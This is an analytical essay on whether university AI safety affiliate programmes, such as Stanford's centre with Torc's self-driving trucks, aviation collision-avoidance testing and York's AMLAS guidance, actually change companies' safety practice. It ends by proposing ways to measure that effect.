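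UIDP describes the measures as illustrative and has a longer list elsewhere. It wrote the guide for programmes in every field, including food and marketing, so it had no particular reason to mention safety. But whether members use the research matters in any field. A food company could report changing a recipe as easily as a truck maker could report changing a planner.

One sign of close relationships that UIDP suggests universities measure is the number of professors who sit on company boards. This measure could mislead a safety centre that tests its members' products, because a seat on a member's board is also a competing interest. The centre could score higher while its professors became less independent.

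The Stanford Center for AI Safety tells prospective members that companies provide "a path to large-scale impact". Its 2026 prospectus lists professors, courses, benefits and sponsors, but no safety results and no product or procedure that a member changed. CRAIG's estimate of $17 in research value for each dollar of dues measures the research available to a member, whether or not the member uses it. CHAI has reported papers and completed doctorates.

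Young centres have good reason to start with papers, which can appear within a year, whereas a change in crash rates might take a decade to detect. They could still ask each member at renewal what it used, on which system, and what it changed. They should ask companies that leave the same questions in the exit interviews UIDP recommends. Those companies might answer more frankly, since their staff no longer need to justify next year's fee to managers.

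### Torc's trucks

Torc has published more about its work with Stanford than most companies would, and the early steps are well documented. Its employees co-wrote the truck study, so the company certainly took part. It is less clear whether the partnership led Stanford to do more safety research than it otherwise would have. The researchers had already applied adaptive stress testing to aircraft and cars, and without Torc they might have spent the same months testing another vehicle.

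Some evidence also suggests that companies use the centres' research. A week after Torc announced its membership, its safety assurance director, Jerry Lopez, told FleetOwner that the company was "leveraging" Stanford's method for comparing road images with training images. In an example from an undated Torc article, such a comparison might show that the company's simulated training data includes many pickup trucks loaded with wooden planks while its data from real roads includes none, so engineers would know what to collect.

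In the same article, Torc says it shares data and perception information with its Stanford partners. Members of Stanford's programmes aren't supposed to share confidential information, so either Torc doesn't regard this data as confidential or it has a separate agreement with the university. If it has a separate agreement, the results of the comparison can't be attributed to the membership alone.

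Neither article reports a result. Torc could have written, for instance, that after it added 5,000 pictures of loaded pickups, its software missed 1 per cent of them in a fixed test, down from 4 per cent. That would show a change to the product and reveal very little to competitors.

Torc probably has records that would show whether it acted on the truck study. In *Building the Torc Driverless Safety Case*, Torc explains that its engineers break broad safety claims into smaller ones they can test, attach evidence to each, and revise the case when the software changes. In the truck study, the researchers attributed five of the simulated crashes they found to the planner. If Torc then corrected the planner, its safety case should link those crashes to a new software version and a repeat of the test. Publishing that entry would be better evidence of the partnership's value than another press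 release.

According to the safety-case article, Torc won't run trucks without a driver until an outside assessor has endorsed the safety case, so a critical assessor could delay the launch. But the article doesn't name the assessor or mention Stanford. Edge Case, a company that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, has worked with Torc on the safety case. There is no sign that the Stanford membership led Torc to adopt this condition, or that Stanford's researchers help decide whether Torc has met it.

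Torc was doing a lot of other things about safety in the same period:

- It presented its own approach to safe machine learning at an engineering congress, apparently before it joined Stanford's centre.
- It became the first publicly announced commercial partner for Guardian, Edge Case's software for tracking hazards during development.
- In May 2026 it joined Mila, the Montreal institute, which gave it a second group of academic researchers to work with.
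- In July 2026 it ran exercises with police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews on a test track in Virginia, to collect data on how emergency vehicles look and behave.

If Torc's trucks become better at recognising fire engines, the July exercises are a much more likely cause than the Stanford membership, which is a more plausible cause of improvements in coping with sensor errors. An overall improvement could have come from any of these efforts, which is a reason to trace particular faults to particular fixes.

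Nobody can yet say whether the partnership has reduced harm on the road. Torc announced in 2025 that it planned to enter the market in 2027, so its trucks have no commercial driverless record.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Methods developed partly at Stanford have come closer to a real safety decision in aviation. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. While developing a replacement, ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave prototypes to a validation team that tried to make them fail in simulation.

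*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes that team's search for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found one in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three.

As in the truck study, the search selected unlucky events, so those percentages are far higher than the risk in flight. In some of the two-aircraft cases, the pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised. In others, a plane in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards the plane it was about to pass. The researchers judged such behaviour extremely rare, and their simulator left out the early traffic alerts that would make it rarer.

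The most useful finding was that ACAS X can give three aircraft the same instruction, so that they keep closing on one another without gaining vertical separation. This can happen because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one climbing while the other descends. When there are three, each aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two.

When Lee and colleagues discussed this with the people developing ACAS X, they learned that the developers of both the old and the new system already knew about the issue and were working on it. The experts who needed the result took it seriously, but the paper doesn't report a fix that followed from it.

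The team also searched 2,700 simulated encounters for cases in which ACAS X allowed a near-collision that the old system would have prevented, and found 28. When they reversed the search, they found 39 cases in which the old system failed and ACAS X didn't. Other simulation studies had also favoured ACAS X, so the result would have given the FAA somewhat more confidence in the replacement.

Some of the cases in which ACAS X did worse came from a deliberate choice. It tends to warn pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when two aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Earlier warnings would mean more false alarms, and pilots might start to distrust the alerts. Better testing helps designers see the drawbacks of each option, but they still have to choose between them, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the tests influenced that choice.

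Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied Reluplex, a Stanford tool that proves properties of neural networks, to 45 prototype networks for the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Engineers were considering the networks as a replacement for a table of more than two gigabytes, which might be too large for certified aircraft hardware. The networks needed less than three megabytes.

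The best-known fault that Reluplex found was one network's incorrect turn advice. Katz and colleagues noted that simulations had already shown the problem. This was the second time a Stanford method had found a fault that the developers knew about.

The proofs were a more distinctive contribution. For 42 of the networks, the researchers showed that the network would never report "clear of conflict" in defined situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Earlier testing with 1.5 million simulated encounters couldn't prove this. But even on these small networks, the method ran out of time on one property for four of the 45.

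A centre that reported the number of violations Reluplex found would also exaggerate its effect on safety. In one test, 35 networks broke the researchers' rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

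It isn't clear that any of this has led to routine use of the tool. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to a type of network often used for images, still cites the aircraft prototypes as a sign of the method's "potential" for real-world networks.

Membership fees did not initially fund either method. An early version of adaptive stress testing appeared in 2015, about three years before the Stanford centre opened. Lee worked at NASA, and the FAA supplied the prototypes, so public bodies provided at least some of the resources. An Intel grant partly funded Reluplex. These cases are therefore evidence for university safety research, and only indirectly for affiliate programmes.

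They do suggest what makes research easier to use. The FAA gave the researchers the system itself, and a development team was waiting for the results and had the authority to act on them. A company that joins a centre can offer both, but paying the annual fee doesn't oblige it to offer either.

### Guidance from York

The University of York has tried to influence companies by publishing guidance that any of them can use without paying York or becoming a member. The guidance, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), came out in 2021. It describes the evidence engineers should collect at each stage of work on a machine-learning component, from its safety requirements through data, training and testing to its installation in a larger system. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, was the main outside funder of the programme that produced AMLAS.

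A company can easily claim to have adopted guidance, but the claim is hard to check. It could cite AMLAS in its safety case after running only the tests it had already planned. It could also use the guidance without citing it. Torc's safety case, like AMLAS, relies on claims backed by evidence, and its article doesn't mention York. But safety engineers were arguing this way long before 2021, so we can't infer influence from the resemblance. More convincing evidence would be a draft of a safety case from before the engineers read the guidance, alongside the final version and a list of the tests they added because of it.

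### More patents are not more safety

The IUCRC scheme, to which CRAIG belongs, is decades older than the AI safety centres, and economists have studied what it does for member companies. In *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers* (2001), Adams, Chiang and Starkey used data on companies' research laboratories and found that membership was associated with more patents and higher research spending. They took this as evidence that the centres help move technology from universities into companies.

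The finding that member laboratories have more patents suggests that members use what they pay for, but laboratories with bigger budgets and more inventions may also be more likely to join. Even if membership caused every additional patent, patent counts would be a poor guide to safety.

A truck maker could patent a planner that saves fuel by making its trucks follow other vehicles more closely, which might cause more crashes. Its research spending could rise because the product keeps failing. Many of the most important safety decisions, such as postponing a launch or telling customers not to use a product in fog, produce no patent and may need no research. Because the Stanford centre releases its software as open source, a company that used it in every truck might have nothing to patent.

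Research spending can also fall when safety work succeeds. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year investigating why its trucks brake for shadows, then finds the cause in a month using a university's method. The trucks are safer and the budget shrinks, but a study that judged the partnership by research spending would count it as a failure.

### Influence without membership

Researchers can put pressure on companies without having them as members. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies for the 2025 index, so the fall doesn't mean every developer became more secretive.

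The index has several advantages over an affiliate programme as a way to influence frontier developers. It covers companies that would never join a programme. It also publishes each company's result where competitors, customers and journalists can read it, so a company that scores badly has a reason to improve by the next edition. The index is also easier to evaluate, because anyone can compare a company's answers to the same question from year to year.

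However, the index measures disclosure. A developer could gain points by publishing a description of its safety tests, even if they are weak and stay that way. An affiliate programme might improve a company's tests without the public knowing. A public score would be nearly useless for fixing a fault in a truck's planner, because outsiders can't see the fault and the company needs an engineer who can find it.

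The Partnership on AI is closer to an affiliate programme, because it relies on regular contact between companies and outsiders. Several large technology companies founded it in 2016, and it brought them together with universities and campaign groups. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

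That is one member's judgement. Access Now wanted companies to accept limits on their products, including a ban on some uses of facial recognition, which is a much bigger request than a professor's suggestion of a better test. Companies may also have made changes that Access Now never saw. Still, its complaint also applies to university programmes. Companies can attend every meeting without changing what they do, so the number of meetings does not show whether a programme has influenced them.

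Access Now's departure was informative because the organisation publicly explained why it left. When a company leaves an affiliate programme, its name usually disappears from a web page without explanation. A professor who stopped working with a member because it ignored every finding could tell outsiders a good deal about whether the programme works, but the professor's centre would lose money if other members took offence.

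### A test of the claim

Testing whether membership improves safety practice requires assessing companies before they join. An assessor from outside the centre could record how each company tests its AI systems, who has the authority to stop a release, how long engineers take to fix a serious fault, and what happens after an incident. The assessor would do the same at similar companies that considered joining but decided against it, and reassess both groups every year. Three years would be a sensible period, since Stanford asks members to stay that long.

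If members' average score for these practices rises from 50 to 70, while the average for similar non-members rises from 50 to 62, the estimated effect of membership is the difference between the two gains, or 8 points. A centre that looked only at its own members would attribute the full 20-point gain to membership.

Kodiak, a self-driving truck company that competes with Torc, shows how large that background improvement can be. It publishes a measure of how ready its system is for driverless use, which rose 12 points between February and October 2026 to reach 96 per cent, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*. Kodiak wasn't on the Stanford centre's member list in February. The measure is the company's own, and readiness isn't the same as safety, but a company about to launch a product will probably improve quickly whether or not it belongs to a university programme.

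An assessor could measure how companies handle safety with the score from Stanford and Accenture's survey of responsible AI, but would need to change it first. The score covers only the risks a company has identified, so a member that learned about five new risks at Stanford's seminars could score lower. The assessor should ask every company about the same list of risks, check documents, and interview engineers as well as executives.

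Companies can improve their safety paperwork without changing what their engineers do. A practical exercise would be harder to fake, and could be used to compare companies in the same industry. The assessor could give each safety team the same simulated driving system with 20 hidden faults and a week to find them. If members' teams improved from finding 8 faults to 14, while other teams improved from 8 to 10, that would be good evidence that members had become better at testing. Teams may try harder during an exercise than in their normal work, but this would apply to both groups.

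Crashes would be the most direct measure but the least practical. Suppose trucks have one serious crash per million miles without membership, and membership cuts that rate by a fifth. If two fleets each drove 100 million miles, we would expect about 100 crashes in the fleet without membership and 80 in the fleet with it. Two equally safe fleets would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in seven. Aurora, the largest of Torc's competitors discussed by FleetOwner, expects to have about 200 trucks late in 2026 and 1,000 by the end of 2027. If each truck drove 100,000 miles a year, a fleet of 1,000 would need a full year to drive 100 million miles.

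**Finding similar companies.** Aurora, Kodiak and Waabi all develop self-driving trucks, and none was on the Stanford centre's list in February 2026. But they differ from Torc in ways that could affect safety. Aurora has far more ambitious fleet plans for the next year than Torc. Kodiak has also worked on military and industrial vehicles, and Waabi is waiting for Volvo to finish validating the truck that will run its software.

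Companies outside the programme can also have ties to universities. Raquel Urtasun, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, founded Waabi, according to BetaKit's *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*. Comparing Torc with Waabi would therefore mean comparing two kinds of academic connection, and might show no difference even if both helped.

Torc already had a chief safety officer and its own ideas about safe machine learning when it joined Stanford's affiliate programme. A company like that would probably have kept improving its safety practices without the programme. Comparing it with a non-member that started with the same safety score would help isolate the programme's effect, but the two companies' managers could still differ in how much they care about safety, and companies whose managers care more are more likely to join.

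A lottery would deal with this. A charity could invite 40 start-ups that want to join a programme and pay the fee for 20 of them, chosen at random. At the ASSET Center's rate of $2,000 a year for early-stage start-ups, three years of fees would come to $120,000. The assessments would cost much more. The simplest way to keep the other 20 answering questions would be to promise them a free membership once the study ended.

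The lottery would show how membership affects start-ups that wouldn't otherwise have paid for it. They might benefit less than Torc, which could spare several engineers to work with Stanford, or more, since a company with five employees and no safety team has more to learn.

The Stanford centre has three named members and CRAIG has 11, too few for a study to reliably detect anything but a large effect. If companies' scores typically differ from the average by about 15 points, then by a common rule of thumb a study with 20 companies in each group could reliably detect an effect of about 13 points or more. With 11 in each group, the effect would have to be about 18 points, and with three the study would be close to worthless. Measuring every company before it joins would reduce the problem, because its later score could then be compared partly with its own earlier one.

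Several centres could pool their data, but membership differs between them. At Stanford's lowest tier it means little more than talks and a logo, while at CRAIG it brings a say over projects. An average across the centres might hide one programme that works and several that don't. The study should at least record how many hours each company's staff spent with researchers, and check whether companies that spent more time improved more.

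If Stanford publishes a good testing method, both members and non-members can use it. Both groups would then improve, and comparing them would make membership look less useful than it was. The assessor could ask non-members which university methods they use and where they learned about them. Without that question, the comparison would show no effect if the whole industry adopted a method that members had paid for, even though that would be the best possible outcome.

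Companies might not agree to the study, because they would have to show an outsider their weaknesses and their lawyers might worry that the records would be used in court after a crash. The assessor could publish only group averages, but with three members, readers could still infer a lot about each company. The centre shouldn't pay for the study or run it, since its income depends on the result.

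A smaller study could start now with a single member, Torc. Torc and the researchers could list the faults that the Stanford work has found in Torc's software, and match each with a similarly serious fault that Torc's own engineers found. They would then record how long each fault took to fix and whether it came back in later versions. If the Stanford faults went unfixed for longer, the findings probably weren't reaching the right engineers. If Torc fixed them just as fast, and its engineers agreed that their usual tests would have missed them, the membership would have changed the truck's software.
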